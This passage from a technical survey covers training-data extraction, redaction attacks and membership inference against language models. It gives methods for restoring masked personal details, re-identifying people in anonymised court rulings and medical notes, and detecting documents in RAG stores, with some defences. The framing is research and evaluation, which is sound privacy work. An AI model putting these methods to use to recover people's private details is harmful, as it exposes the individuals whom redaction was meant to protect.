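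In the next experiment, which used the fill-in-the-middle format, Von Arx and Dieudonné kept the total context at 100 tokens and moved it step by step from the suffix to the prefix. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, fell from 60.2 with only a suffix to 27.9 with only a prefix. The correct token was among the model's 40 most likely choices 77.6% of the time with only a suffix and 85.5% of the time with only a prefix.

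These two figures reflect both memorisation and ordinary predictability. The 77.6% is high partly because many words in any text are common, and partly because the measure supplies the correct earlier tokens of the hidden span. The researchers found the same trend in every group, including excerpts that appeared only once, which the models had hardly memorised. A prefix must therefore help the model predict text in general as well as recall memorised text.

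To measure the effect of each side separately, they took the excerpts that appeared 128 times and replaced the prefix, the suffix or both with unrelated passages of the same length from other books. Replacing the suffix reduced the model's success somewhat, and replacing the prefix reduced it much more. The model evidently uses the suffix, but even after training on rearranged text it depends mainly on the words before the gap. A tester who hides a span near the beginning of a passage is therefore likely to miss memorised text that the model could restore with a longer prefix.

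Position within the whole document also matters. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues trained left-to-right models on repeated book excerpts, each filling the context window (the text a model can process at once). Their 8-billion-parameter model saw 500 of these excerpts 128 times each. When given only the first 50 tokens of each as a prefix, it reproduced the next 8,000 without error for 248 of them. Recall dropped sharply when the prefix started even 64 tokens later, and a longer prefix made up for only part of the loss. Von Arx and Dieudonné likewise found much more memorisation at the start of their excerpts than at random places.

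This effect may be weaker in commercial models, because copies of a popular book can start at different places in the context window. But a tester usually doesn't know where the training passages began, so a model that fails on passages from the middle of a book could still reproduce much of the book from a better starting point.

### Infilling extraction from diffusion models

A diffusion model can restore tokens anywhere in a text, so a test that shows only a prefix uses a small part of what it can do. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, define a more general test. For a training text *x* of *n* tokens, the tester chooses a mask *m*, a list of *n* zeros and ones in which a one means that the token is hidden. If *g* is the model's restoration procedure and x ⊗ m is the text with those tokens masked, the model has extracted the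 text when

g(x ⊗ m) = x.

Every completion test is a special case, in which the mask is a run of zeros followed by a run of ones. Wang and Asokan compared five patterns on passages of 100 tokens, always leaving 50 visible:

- **Prefix:** the first 50 tokens are visible.
- **Suffix:** the last 50 are visible.
- **Edge:** the first 25 and the last 25 are visible.
- **Middle:** 50 tokens in the middle are visible.
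- **Random:** 50 randomly chosen tokens are visible.

The tests used two scores. The attack success rate is the share of passages that the model restores without error. The token-wise extraction rate is the average share of hidden tokens that it restores correctly. A model that restores 28 of 50 hidden tokens in every passage has a token-wise extraction rate of 56% and an attack success rate of zero.

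The researchers tested LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, two open diffusion models whose original training data is not public. To have texts the models had certainly seen, they trained each model further, making five passes over 10,000 sequences from the Pile. They either trained all the model's parameters (full fine-tuning) or used LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters. The models restored one token per step, and the test covered 5,000 passages. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

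| Model and training | Prefix | Suffix | Edge | Middle | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, full | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Dream-7B, full | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| LLaDA-8B, LoRA | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Dream-7B, LoRA | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The edge pattern had the highest rate in every row, two to three and a half times that of the prefix pattern. But the counts are small. For the fully fine-tuned LLaDA, 0.41% is about 20 passages and 0.18% is nine. Wang and Asokan compared members with non-members only in their tests of personal details, so some of these 20 passages may be easy to guess from the text on both sides. The edge pattern kept its advantage when they varied the visible text from 30 to 70 tokens.

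The token-wise results are very different. The fully fine-tuned LLaDA restored 56% of the hidden tokens with the random pattern, 5% with the prefix pattern and 8% with the edge pattern. Most randomly hidden tokens have visible neighbours, so a model can infer many of them from grammar alone. Wang and Asokan rightly treat the attack success rate as the better measure of memorisation.

Wang and Asokan also trained LLaDA and Dream on 10,000 pairs of user requests and answers. Given the request, the models reproduced the answer exactly about 10% of the time. Given the answer, LLaDA reproduced the request 3.4% of the time and Dream 1.8%. A left-to-right model can also work back from an answer by scoring proposed requests on how likely each makes that answer, provided the right request is among them. Wang and Asokan therefore go too far when they say that left-to-right models can't recover requests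 from answers.

### Email addresses and phone numbers

To test whether the models could restore personal details, Wang and Asokan trained them on 10,000 messages from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from the failed energy company. They then hid parts of messages containing email addresses or phone numbers. In a further test, which they call targeted infilling, they hid only the address or number, as in a redacted copy of the training data that someone might obtain. The table shows recall, the percentage of hidden details that the fully fine-tuned models restored exactly.

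| Detail and model | Prefix | Suffix | Edge | Middle | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, LLaDA-8B | 1.95 | 2.20 | 6.33 | 2.71 | 40.5 |
| Email, Dream-7B | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 10.8 |
| Phone, LLaDA-8B | 1.75 | 1.43 | 4.56 | 4.56 | 28.9 |
| Phone, Dream-7B | 3.31 | 1.31 | 3.81 | 3.53 | 35.8 |

Targeted infilling is much easier because the model sees the rest of the text and has to restore only a few tokens. In the first four patterns, it must also write the surrounding text, and an early mistake can keep it from producing the address.

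Wang and Asokan checked in two ways whether the models were guessing. On Enron messages left out of training, LLaDA's recall was at most 0.16% with any of the first four patterns. Before fine-tuning, targeted infilling recovered only 1.4% of email addresses and 0.3% of phone numbers from LLaDA, and 2.1% and 0.1% from Dream. These results are striking because earlier studies of BERT models trained on clinical notes had failed to recover personal details reliably.

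However, neither check shows that all of the 40.5% came from memory. Many Enron addresses consist of a first name, a dot, a last name and the company's domain. A model could learn that format from other messages and apply it to a name that is visible in the passage. The untrained model had less chance to learn the format, and Wang and Asokan did not report targeted infilling on unseen messages. The phone numbers are better evidence of memory, since a person's name doesn't reveal their number.

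### The comparison with a left-to-right model

Wang and Asokan gave LLaMA2-7B, a left-to-right model of similar size, the same additional training. Given a prefix of all the text in the passage up to the address, LLaMA2 restored 35.9% of the email addresses, LLaDA 16.3% and Dream 2.9%. LLaDA's 40.5% with targeted infilling is higher than LLaMA2's result, but only LLaDA was also given the suffix.

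LLaMA2's recall rose by 14 percentage points to 49.9% when it could also use the suffix, through a method that samples 16 candidates and keeps the one that best fits the whole passage. This is the fairer comparison, and the left-to-right model has higher recall than the diffusion models in it. The same method raised recall to 23.4% for LLaDA and 4.7% for Dream, well below their results with targeted infilling, so diffusion models benefit most from reading the suffix directly.

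The comparison has other weaknesses. The three models had been trained on different data beforehand, and the Enron emails are so widely copied that any of the models may already have been trained on some of them. Wang and Asokan call the comparison exploratory.

Luo and colleagues had made a closer comparison a few months earlier. They trained a left-to-right model and a diffusion model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data with the same set-up, then trained both on a single pass through Enron emails. They gave each model the 100 tokens before an email address and calculated its chance of producing the address exactly. They counted an address as extractable if a model had at least a 50% chance of producing it in 10,000 attempts, which requires a chance of only about 1 in 14,000 per attempt.

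Of 3,000 addresses, 213 could be extracted from the left-to-right model and 16 from the diffusion model. The number was 179 for LLaDA-8B, a much larger diffusion model trained with about a hundred times as much computing power. Luo and colleagues concluded that diffusion models leak less than left-to-right models when both are given only a prefix.

Wang and Asokan also found that LLaMA2 did much better than the diffusion models when given only a prefix. Their results conflict only with the wider conclusion that diffusion models are safer. The prefix test matches the training of a left-to-right model, which learns to predict each word from the words before it. A diffusion model is trained on randomly masked text, which almost never includes a passage with its first half intact and its second half missing. There are about 10²⁹ ways to hide 50 of 100 tokens, and only one of them hides the second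 half.

### Choosing masks and decoding settings

The variety of masks also makes a single test unreliable. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how much better models predicted hidden tokens after fine-tuning than before, using 100 random masks on each text. The improvement varied with the mask by about 0.10 (one standard deviation), while the average difference between members and non-members was about 0.06. A single mask can easily make a member look like a non-member, so they combined the results of many masks.

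*JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) hides the tokens to which the model gave a low probability before fine-tuning, much as Ravichander and colleagues hide surprising words. This raised the average AUC over that of an earlier method that uses many masks, from 0.82 to 0.90 on LLaDA and from 0.85 to 0.94 on Dream.

The number of steps and the order in which the model restores the text also affect the result. When Luo and colleagues made LLaDA restore everything in one step, only 9 addresses were extractable instead of 179. They prove that more steps raise the probability of an exact match if the order of restoration stays the same and correct context never makes the rest harder to restore. From this they argue that left-to-right decoding, with one token per step, sets an upper limit on memorisation, but their proof doesn't compare different orders. Wang and Asokan found that LLaDA restored fewer addresses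 when they made it work through the text in small blocks, which is close to left-to-right order. Recall was highest with the largest blocks, which let it fill in any position first.

*DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes a fast open model that refines blocks of 256 tokens and produces about 20 tokens each time it runs. A model may recite less at such speeds even if it has memorised just as much, so testers should also try slower settings.

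None of the results on personal data measures what diffusion models memorise in their original training. Wang and Asokan ended training with five passes over 10,000 sequences, an easy case like the deliberate contamination of GPT-3.5 with GPQA. Luo and colleagues also tested addresses from emails they had just trained the models on. These results may describe fairly well what happens when a company adapts a model to its own files, but they don't estimate how much the public versions of LLaDA or Dream would reveal.

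DiffusionGemma's developers made it by further training Gemma 4, a left-to-right model, so it may have inherited texts that Gemma 4 memorised in their normal order. It can still write from left to right with only a small loss of quality, so a tester could give it the same gap in left-to-right and diffusion modes and compare how much of the hidden text it restores.

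## Restoring personal details in redacted documents

The diffusion models that restored email addresses and phone numbers in Enron messages had trained on those messages. Privacy researchers run the same kind of test on medical notes, court rulings and company documents, hiding a name, address or number and checking whether a model can restore it. If it can, the model may have memorised the detail from an unredacted copy in its training data, or the rest of the document may contain enough information for someone who has never seen the original to work it out.

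Suppose a clinic's letter says "Ines Calder was treated for a kidney infection in March", and someone blanks out the name. Thousands of people could fit that sentence, so if a model that the clinic trained on its own letters fills in "Ines Calder", it has almost certainly memorised the name. Now suppose the letter also says that the patient was mayor of Eastmoor from 2011 to 2015, and a model that was not trained on those letters fills in the same name. That model has identified her from the office she held, which the redaction should have covered as well as her name.

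When the clinic's own model restores the name in the letter about the mayor, it is hard to tell whether it memorised the letter or inferred the name from the remaining text. To distinguish the two, the tester can compare it with a second model trained in the same way but without this letter. Suppose the clinic's model gives the name a probability of 0.6. If the second model gives it 0.001, the clinic's model has memorised the letter and should not be released. If the second model gives it 0.55, the remaining text identifies the patient and the clinic needs to redact more. In that case, the clinic's model might also have memorised the letter, which the tester could check by removing the words about the mayor and running both models again.

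### Extraction, reconstruction and inference

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, studied memorised details and defined three attacks, which differ in what the attacker knows:

- **Extraction:** the attacker knows nothing about the training texts, has the model generate a lot of text, and collects the names and numbers in it.
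- **Reconstruction:** the attacker has a training text with the personal details masked and tries to restore one of them, such as the city in a sentence about where John Doe lives.
- **Inference:** the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right answer, such as London and Liverpool.

Reconstruction is an ordinary fill-in-the-blank test, and inference is a multiple-choice version of it. Lukas and colleagues tried all three on GPT-2, a family of left-to-right models that OpenAI released in 2019. They trained the models further on rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, on Enron emails, and on Yelp reviews of doctors and other health services.

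An earlier attack gave the model the prefix and took its most probable continuation as the answer. This ignores the suffix, which often says more about a person than the prefix does. In an email, for instance, the recipient's name usually comes first and everything useful comes after it. Lukas and colleagues therefore sampled candidates from the prefix and ranked them with the help of the suffix:

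1. RoBERTa, a public model similar to BERT, fills any other masks in the passage so that it reads like normal text.
2. The model under attack continues the prefix many times, and a name-recognition program collects the names it produces. The main experiment used 64 candidates.
3. The attacker puts each candidate in the gap and computes the model's perplexity on the whole passage.
4. The candidate with the lowest perplexity is the answer.

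A name scores well if it fits both the prefix and the suffix, as in the Bayes' rule calculation for left-to-right models, but the attacker compares only the sampled names, not every possible fill.

The fills in the first step are only plausible guesses. One example sentence describes a murder by two people in a bar near the Rhine, with both names masked. If the attacker wants the second name, RoBERTa might fill the first gap with "Peter". This makes the sentence easier for GPT-2 to process, but it is not evidence of who the first person was.

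The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2 Large. The first three columns of results are for reconstructing people's names, and the last two are for inference with 100 candidates.

| Training texts | Prefix only | Sample and rank | Sample and rank, private training | Inference | Inference, private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court rulings | 5.81 | 18.27 | 0.55 | 70.11 | 8.32 |
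| Enron emails | 1.75 | 12.68 | 0.55 | 50.50 | 3.78 |
| Health reviews | 0.65 | 1.69 | 0.35 | 28.31 | 4.29 |

Using the suffix made reconstruction about three times as successful on court rulings and about seven times as successful on emails. The main difficulty was getting the correct name onto the list of candidates. On the Enron emails, the attack chose the correct name about 70% of the time when it was on the list, but often it was not. This also explains much of the gap between reconstruction and inference, where the list always contains the answer.

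### What private training prevents

The columns for private training refer to differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training to limit how much any single record can affect the model. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, M is the training process and O is any set of possible results, then

P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. Lukas and colleagues used ε = 8, which allows a result to be almost 3,000 times as likely with a record as without it. This formal guarantee is loose, but the attacks did far worse in practice than it allows. Extraction from the model trained on court rulings found 23% of the personal details without private training and 3% with it. The noise also made the model worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity on new rulings from 9 to 14.

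Differential privacy protects single records, so it protects a detail less when many records contain it. Without differential privacy, a detail that occurred twice as often leaked about twice as often. Some details that occurred only once also leaked, but none of these did when the model was trained with differential privacy.

Lukas and colleagues also tried masking personal details before training. Reconstruction fell to 0% and inference to 1%, which is the rate expected from random guessing among 100 candidates. But they used the same software to mask the details and to measure the leaks, so the model could have leaked any type of detail the software missed without the leak being counted.

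The test excluded every detail that GPT-2 could already supply before the additional training, to avoid counting guesses as memory. This removed famous people and names that the surrounding text gives away, as when an email greets a masked person and then mentions the website johndoe.com. It didn't remove everything a model can infer, because training on thousands of court rulings also teaches it which names are common in them. Hiding names in rulings that the model had not trained on would better measure how often it guesses correctly. Still, the privately trained model had learned from the same rulings and chose correctly only 8% of the time, so guessing is unlikely to explain much of the 70%.

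These results are from small, old models, but later attacks use the same two steps. *R.R.* (2025) repeatedly prompts a model for candidates and then ranks them. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) also corrects for answers that the model favours regardless of the person. It compares a candidate's probability after a prefix about the target with its probability after a generic prefix, such as "The date of birth is". If 1 January 1980 is equally probable after both, the attack ranks the date lower because the person's name did not make it more likely.

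### BERT and patient notes

Hospitals that want to share a model trained on patient notes need to know whether it would reveal who has which illness. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on about 1.2 million notes from MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records. The collection contains no real names, so they gave the patients random ones. They then masked the condition in sentences of the form "[name] is a patient with [condition]" and ranked all possible conditions by how well they fitted.

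When the list of conditions came from diagnosis codes, BERT's ranking had an AUC of 0.61, meaning that 61% of the time it ranked a condition the patient had above one the patient didn't have. Chance would give 50%. But ranking conditions by how common they are, without using the patient's name, gave an AUC of 0.93.

Lehman and colleagues made the task easier by training another model only on sentences that state a patient's name and one of their conditions. On a second list of conditions, taken from the text of the notes, this model scored 0.78, well below the 0.93 for ranking by frequency. They also trained a small classifier on BERT's internal representations to recognise the right conditions. It scored 0.917 given the name and the condition, and 0.932 given the condition alone. With the original BERT, which had never seen the notes, it scored 0.917 from the condition alone. The classifier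 had evidently learned which conditions are common, without using memorised details about individual patients.

When a BERT model trained on medical notes writes a patient's name next to a condition, a reader can't rely on the pairing being correct. The team had such a model write text freely, and 23.5% of the sentences with a patient's name also mentioned a condition that a patient of that name had, compared with 12.2% for the original BERT. Vakili and Dalianis (2021), in *Are Clinical BERT Models Privacy Preserving?*, repeated this with the same model and better sampling methods. They found a correct condition in 24% to 26% of such sentences and a wrong one in 28% to 29%. A model trained on medical notes probably writes about illness more often, so it also pairs names with the right illness by accident more often. About a tenth of the apparent matches came from the name or word "Max". Vakili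 and Dalianis did find a few passages that the model seems to have memorised.

The original BERT is an imperfect control because it lacks both medical training and the patients' names. *KART* (Nakamura, Hanaoka and colleagues, 2021) instead compared two BERT models trained on the same 100,000 notes, the first with invented personal details added to the notes and the second without them. In the easiest setting, the attacker knew the patients' full names and had the anonymised notes. The attack produced pairs of names and diseases, of which 3.50% were correct with the first model and 3.14% with the second.

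The second model had no information about which patient had which disease, so its 3.14% is the guessing rate. At most about 0.36 percentage points of the first model's rate can be due to memorisation, and a gap that small could easily be chance. Without the second model for comparison, the first model's 351 correct pairs per 10,000 generated documents would have looked like a serious leak.

These negative results come from fairly simple attacks on a model that is poor at generating text. Names are also hard to recover from MIMIC-III because only 0.3% of its sentences contain a patient's last name. Lehman and colleagues warn that larger models and better attacks might succeed. The GPT-2 results on court rulings show that names can leak when training texts repeat them often.

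### Scoring a redaction

A redaction can fail even if no model has memorised the document. Privacy researchers distinguish direct identifiers, such as a name or phone number, from quasi-identifiers, which identify someone only in combination. US health privacy rules list 18 kinds of identifier to remove from medical records. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) points out that a child with cancer may still be identifiable from the hospital's name, a rare diagnosis and a treatment date.

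To test for this, researchers give the redacted document to a strong model and ask it to restore what is missing. Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules Using Instruction Tuning*, score the result as

reconstruction accuracy = M / N,

where N is the number of sensitive tokens that the redaction removed and M is the number that the model restored exactly. They leave out punctuation and common words such as "the". The ideal score is zero, and they regard anything below 0.1 as strong redaction.

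They trained Phi 3.5, a small Microsoft model, to redact whatever a user describes in ordinary language, including contract terms and financial results. It removed over 95% of the material that human annotators had marked. When they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to fill the gaps, its reconstruction accuracy was below 0.1.

That result is hard to interpret because Arunagiri and colleagues don't report how many documents they tested or how often Claude would guess such tokens correctly. The formula also gives every token the same weight. Suppose a report has 200 redacted tokens, four of which make up a client's name. If the model restores only those four, the score is 0.02, even though the redaction was meant to hide the client's identity. If it instead restores 30 instances of "million" and "dollars", which reveal nothing sensitive, the score is 0.15.

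Long passages also lower the score. Few models could reproduce a hidden contract clause word for word, but a model might well work out what the clause says. Because N counts only removed tokens, a name that the redactor missed throughout the document doesn't affect the score. Testers therefore need to report reconstruction accuracy separately for each type of detail, along with the share of sensitive material that the redactor removed.

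A low score also shows only that one attacker failed. That attacker, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from 2024 and had only the redacted document. A real attacker could use a newer model and search for news reports about the same events.

### Anonymised court rulings

News reports made a large difference in a study of Swiss court rulings. In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) asked several models to name the anonymised people in 7,673 rulings by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Only the court knew the real names, so it checked the promising answers. Two small models trained on legal texts identified the same person, and the other models identified no one. The study tested GPT-4 only on the 50 rulings where other models had made the most reasonable guesses, and it replied that the text did not name the person. This may reflect its training to protect privacy as much as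 a lack of knowledge.

Nyffenegger and colleagues then took seven rulings in which they had already identified the person by hand. They collected about 100 related newspaper articles for each and mixed in 1,000 unrelated ones. For each ruling, a search program picked the five most relevant passages, and GPT-4 read them alongside a summary of the ruling. It identified five of the seven people but gave the full name of only one. Without the articles, no model identified anyone.

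The comparison with and without articles rules out memory as the main explanation. GPT-4 identified the people by combining facts in the rulings with facts in the news. The researchers chose cases they knew were solvable and supplied the right articles, so five out of seven is not an estimate of the risk for rulings in general. They also found that identifying a person usually took several articles, each with a different piece of information.

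GPT-4 scored 71% without any help on Wikipedia biographies with the person's name masked. The measure was generous. A model had five guesses, and a guess counted as correct if it matched any part of the name, so "Max Orwell" was accepted for George Orwell. Paraphrasing the biographies lowered the score for a group of the best open models only from 35% to 33%, which suggests that they recognised people more by the facts of their lives than by the article's wording. Removing the name from a famous person's biography therefore does little to anonymise it, but most people in court rulings are not famous.

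### Infilling with background documents

Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, measured how much an attacker gains from background documents. For each masked detail, a program searched a database for relevant passages, and a language model used them to fill the gap. The model's answer was added to the document before the next gap was filled. They ran this attack with four levels of background knowledge on Wikipedia biographies, 127 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights and 298 synthetic patient notes. The table shows the percentage of masked details that their smaller model, with 335 million parameters, restored exactly.

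| Documents | No background | General background | Plus originals of other documents | Plus original of this document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies | 6.3 | 7.6 | 9.6 | 80.1 |
| Court rulings | 0.8 | 11.3 | 14.3 | 66.0 |
| Synthetic patient notes | 18.3 | 18.9 | 42.3 | 90.9 |

Charpentier and Lison report that a model can recover as many as 80% of masked details in biographies when the unredacted original is in the database, since it only has to find the right passage and copy from it. Without the original, the model restored less than 10% of the details in biographies and less than 15% in court rulings. It restored less than 1% of the direct identifiers in court rulings.

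Even the general background for the court rulings favoured the attacker. Besides real legal summaries and reports, it contained a news article, a blog post and a court report about each case, all written by a language model. The 11.3% therefore applies to someone who can find detailed coverage of the case. Charpentier and Lison acknowledge that the original rulings are also public, so the models may have trained on them. Memory probably contributed little, since the model restored less than 1% of the details without background documents.

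With no background documents, a larger model, Mistral with 12 billion parameters, restored only 0.9% of the details in court rulings exactly, but it scored 25.4% on a measure that gives credit for each correct word. If the original is "14 May 2003" and the model writes "14 March 2003", two of the three words match, so the model gets most of the credit for a false date. The date still fits the sentence, so an attacker without the original can't easily tell that it's false.

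The team also trained a program to pick out the person concerned from a list of all 127 names in the court rulings. With the gaps unfilled, the right name was among its top ten 28% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. After Mistral filled the gaps using general background, this rose to 33%. Most of the clues to a person's identity were therefore already in the text left visible by the redaction. Few real attackers, however, would have such a short list of candidates.

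In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025), Charpentier and Lison tried to improve the attack on the same rulings. An early mistake can mislead the model in later gaps, so they had it fill the gaps in several orders and chose the answers with the highest total probability. They also compared two versions of Qwen3 4B, one of which reasons before answering. With the original ruling in the database, the reasoning version restored 57.2% of the details and the other version 48.7%. With only general background, the figures were 15.3% and 14.5% overall, and 6.6% and 6.9% for direct identifiers. Reasoning mainly helped this small model find answers that the database already contained. A larger model might work out unstated details better, but Charpentier and Lison did not test one.

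## Testing whether the hidden text is in the model's input or document store

When Charpentier and Lison hid details in Wikipedia biographies, their model restored far more of them with the original biography in its database than without it. The model was the same both times, so the extra correct answers came from the biography rather than from memorized training text. Testers can use the same comparison to find out whether a system had a particular text available when it answered.

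### How much the document adds

Information is input-specific if a model can get it from the document it has been given, but not from its training or from the visible part of a redacted copy. To measure it, let *h* be the hidden span, *r* the redacted text and *d* the full document. The gain from having the document is

G = log₂ P(h | r, d) − log₂ P(h | r).

This is the number of bits by which the document lowers the surprisal of the hidden span. *Reconstruction Probing* (Kim, Khilnani and colleagues, 2023) used a similar difference to study models like BERT. It compared how well a model could reconstruct the tokens of a sentence from its internal representation of one word, with and without the influence of the surrounding context.

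Suppose an invented company memo says "The Kestrel Street branch will close in March because the landlord is doubling the rent." The tester hides "Kestrel", and the model gives it a probability of 0.0001 from the redacted sentence alone and 0.98 with the full memo in the prompt. The gain is log₂(0.98 / 0.0001), or about 13.3 bits. If the tester hides "landlord" instead, the probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.99, a gain of only 0.7 bits. Only a correct fill for "Kestrel" is good evidence that the model had the memo, because the model would often guess "landlord" without it.

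If the model had memorised the memo in training, it might give "Kestrel" a probability of 0.9 without the document. The gain would then be 0.1 bits, even though the memo was in the prompt. A small gain therefore shows only that the document added little to what the model could already work out or recall, not that the document was missing.

Many systems don't output probabilities, so testers often measure the gain in accuracy instead. If a model restores 19 of 20 hidden words with the document and 4 without it, the gain is 75 percentage points. This measure is cruder because it misses any gain in probability that doesn't change the model's answer.

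The baseline also depends on what else is in the prompt. Another memo from the same company might mention the Kestrel Street branch, so a tester who wants to know what this memo adds should include similar documents in both conditions.

### A mask-based test of document stores

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a document store for the passages most similar to a user's question. The system adds these passages to the prompt, and a language model uses them to write the answer.

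Users usually can't see what is in the document store. A publisher may want to know whether it contains a copyrighted article, and a hospital may worry that an outsider could find out whether it contains a particular patient's record. *Mask-based Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2025) introduces a fill-in-the-blank test for whether a given document is in the store. A "member" here is a document in the store, whether or not the model trained on it.

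The test has three steps:

1. **Choosing the words.** The tester divides the document into equal parts and hides one word in each. A second model, GPT-2 XL, picks the word that is hardest to predict, as the reference models did in the tests on novels and news.
2. **Asking the system.** The tester sends the document with its numbered gaps and asks for the missing words. The redacted text is so similar to the original that the search program will probably find the original if it is in the store, and the model can then copy the answers from it.
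3. **Deciding.** If the share of correct words is above a threshold, the tester concludes that the document is in the store. Thresholds between 50% and 70% worked about equally well.

The test measures a word's difficulty by its rank among GPT-2 XL's predictions for the next word, based only on the text before the gap. The system being tested also gets the text after the gap, so some words that are hard for GPT-2 XL may be easy for the system.

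Choosing words by rank alone caused practical problems. GPT-2 splits the medicine name "canestan" into "can", "est" and "an", and hiding one piece leaves a gap that is hard to fill even with access to the original text. Models also tend to correct misspellings, so a system that finds "nearlt" in the document may answer "nearly". Liu and colleagues hid the whole word when it was split into pieces, accepted corrected spellings, and never hid two neighbouring words, because models confused the gaps.

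They tested the method with GPT-4o-mini on three collections: patient-doctor conversations from HealthCareMagic, web passages from MS MARCO, and shortened Wikipedia articles from Natural Questions. They put 80% of each collection in the store (members) and left out the rest (non-members). On the medical conversations, the system restored about 90% of the hidden words in members and 20% in non-members. The table compares the AUC of several methods.

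| Method | HealthCareMagic | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-based test | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Words chosen by a chat model | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| No handling of split or misspelled words | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Words chosen at random | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Completing the second half | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Asking whether the text is in the context | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

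Asking the system whether a document was in its store worked no better than chance. The question contains the whole document, so the text is always in the context, whether or not it is in the store. Asking the system to fill random gaps worked better than asking for the second half of the document, and choosing the hidden words carefully improved the result considerably. On Wikipedia articles, however, the words GPT-2 XL chose worked worse than random ones until the researchers dealt with split and misspelled words.

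The test's AUC figures are good, but its yes-or-no verdicts are much less impressive. Liu and colleagues describe a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members, but their precision, recall and accuracy figures are generally consistent only if about 80% of the documents were members. With that mix, a rule that flags every document as a member would have an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.89. The mask-based test scored between 0.88 and 0.90. Its precision and recall would then imply a false-positive rate of about 10% on the medical conversations, 34% on MS MARCO and 40% on the Wikipedia articles. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which favours a lenient rule when most documents are members.

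The test can also miss members. The search program failed to find the original for 13% of the medical conversations, probably because many consultations resemble one another. Hiding more words makes the search slightly harder and forces the tester to include easier words, so Liu and colleagues recommend between 5 and 15 gaps. *MrM* (2025) applies the idea to stores of images by hiding objects in a picture. The tester must hide enough that the model can't describe the object without the original, but not so much that the search fails.

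### Newer tests

Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, repeated the mask-based test with four language models. They also introduced MEntA, a test that uses five open questions about the document instead of gaps. It splits each answer into separate claims and uses another model to check whether the document supports them. An answer earns a point if at least one claim is supported and loses a point if the system says it doesn't know. Four supported answers and one "I don't know" give a score of (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6.

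The table shows results on NFCorpus, a collection of medical documents, with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. "Found" is the percentage of members that each test detects at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Model | Mask-based, AUC | Mask-based, found | MEntA, AUC | MEntA, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4-14B | 0.874 | 64.4 | 0.989 | 78.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.827 | 25.3 | 0.935 | 36.3 |
| CommandR-7B | 0.708 | 30.2 | 0.973 | 42.2 |
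| Gemma2-2B | 0.522 | 1.7 | 0.836 | 33.8 |

The mask-based test was almost useless with Gemma2-2B, the smallest model. It was probably poor at filling several numbered gaps at once and reporting them in the required format, since it gave useful answers to the open questions. Part of the variation between models may come from the choice of words, because Nguyen and colleagues had each model choose the words it would later have to restore. A low score can mean that the model failed at the task even though the document was in its input. A tester can check for this with a document that is definitely in the store.

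When asked an open question, a model can give an answer that the document supports without having seen the document. If a medical paper reports that a drug lowers blood pressure, for example, the model may know this from many other sources. The answers in a mask-based test are exact words, so the tester can hide words that the model is unlikely to guess from general knowledge.

Neither test measures the gain for a single document, since the tester can't remove the document from the store and ask again. Nguyen and colleagues mention a method, SMA, that does something similar by switching retrieval on and off and looking for words that depend on it. This distinguishes text retrieved from the store from text the model memorized, but outsiders can rarely control retrieval this way. If they know which underlying model the system uses and can access it separately, they could ask it the same questions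 without retrieval.

### Defences

*E-MIA* (2026) reports that rewording each query before the search, which operators might do to keep a store's contents secret, lowered the mask-based test's scores by only about 0.01. A reworded document is presumably still close enough to the original for the search program to find it. The review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that these tests exploit the same improvement in answers that makes retrieval worthwhile.

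Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, use the similarity itself as a warning sign. An ordinary question is moderately similar to several documents, while a document with a few gaps is extremely similar to one. Their defence, Mirabel, computes the query's similarity to all *n* documents in the store. It sets aside the highest value, calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the others, and flags the query if the highest value exceeds

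τ = μ + σ√(2 ln n) + cσ / √(2 ln n).

The first two terms estimate the highest similarity expected from *n* documents if the similarities followed a normal distribution. The third term adds a margin, with c ≈ 2.97 at the 5% significance level. For a store of 10,000 documents with a mean similarity of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold is about 0.70. A question whose best match scores 0.60 would pass, but a redacted document that matches its original at 0.95 would not.

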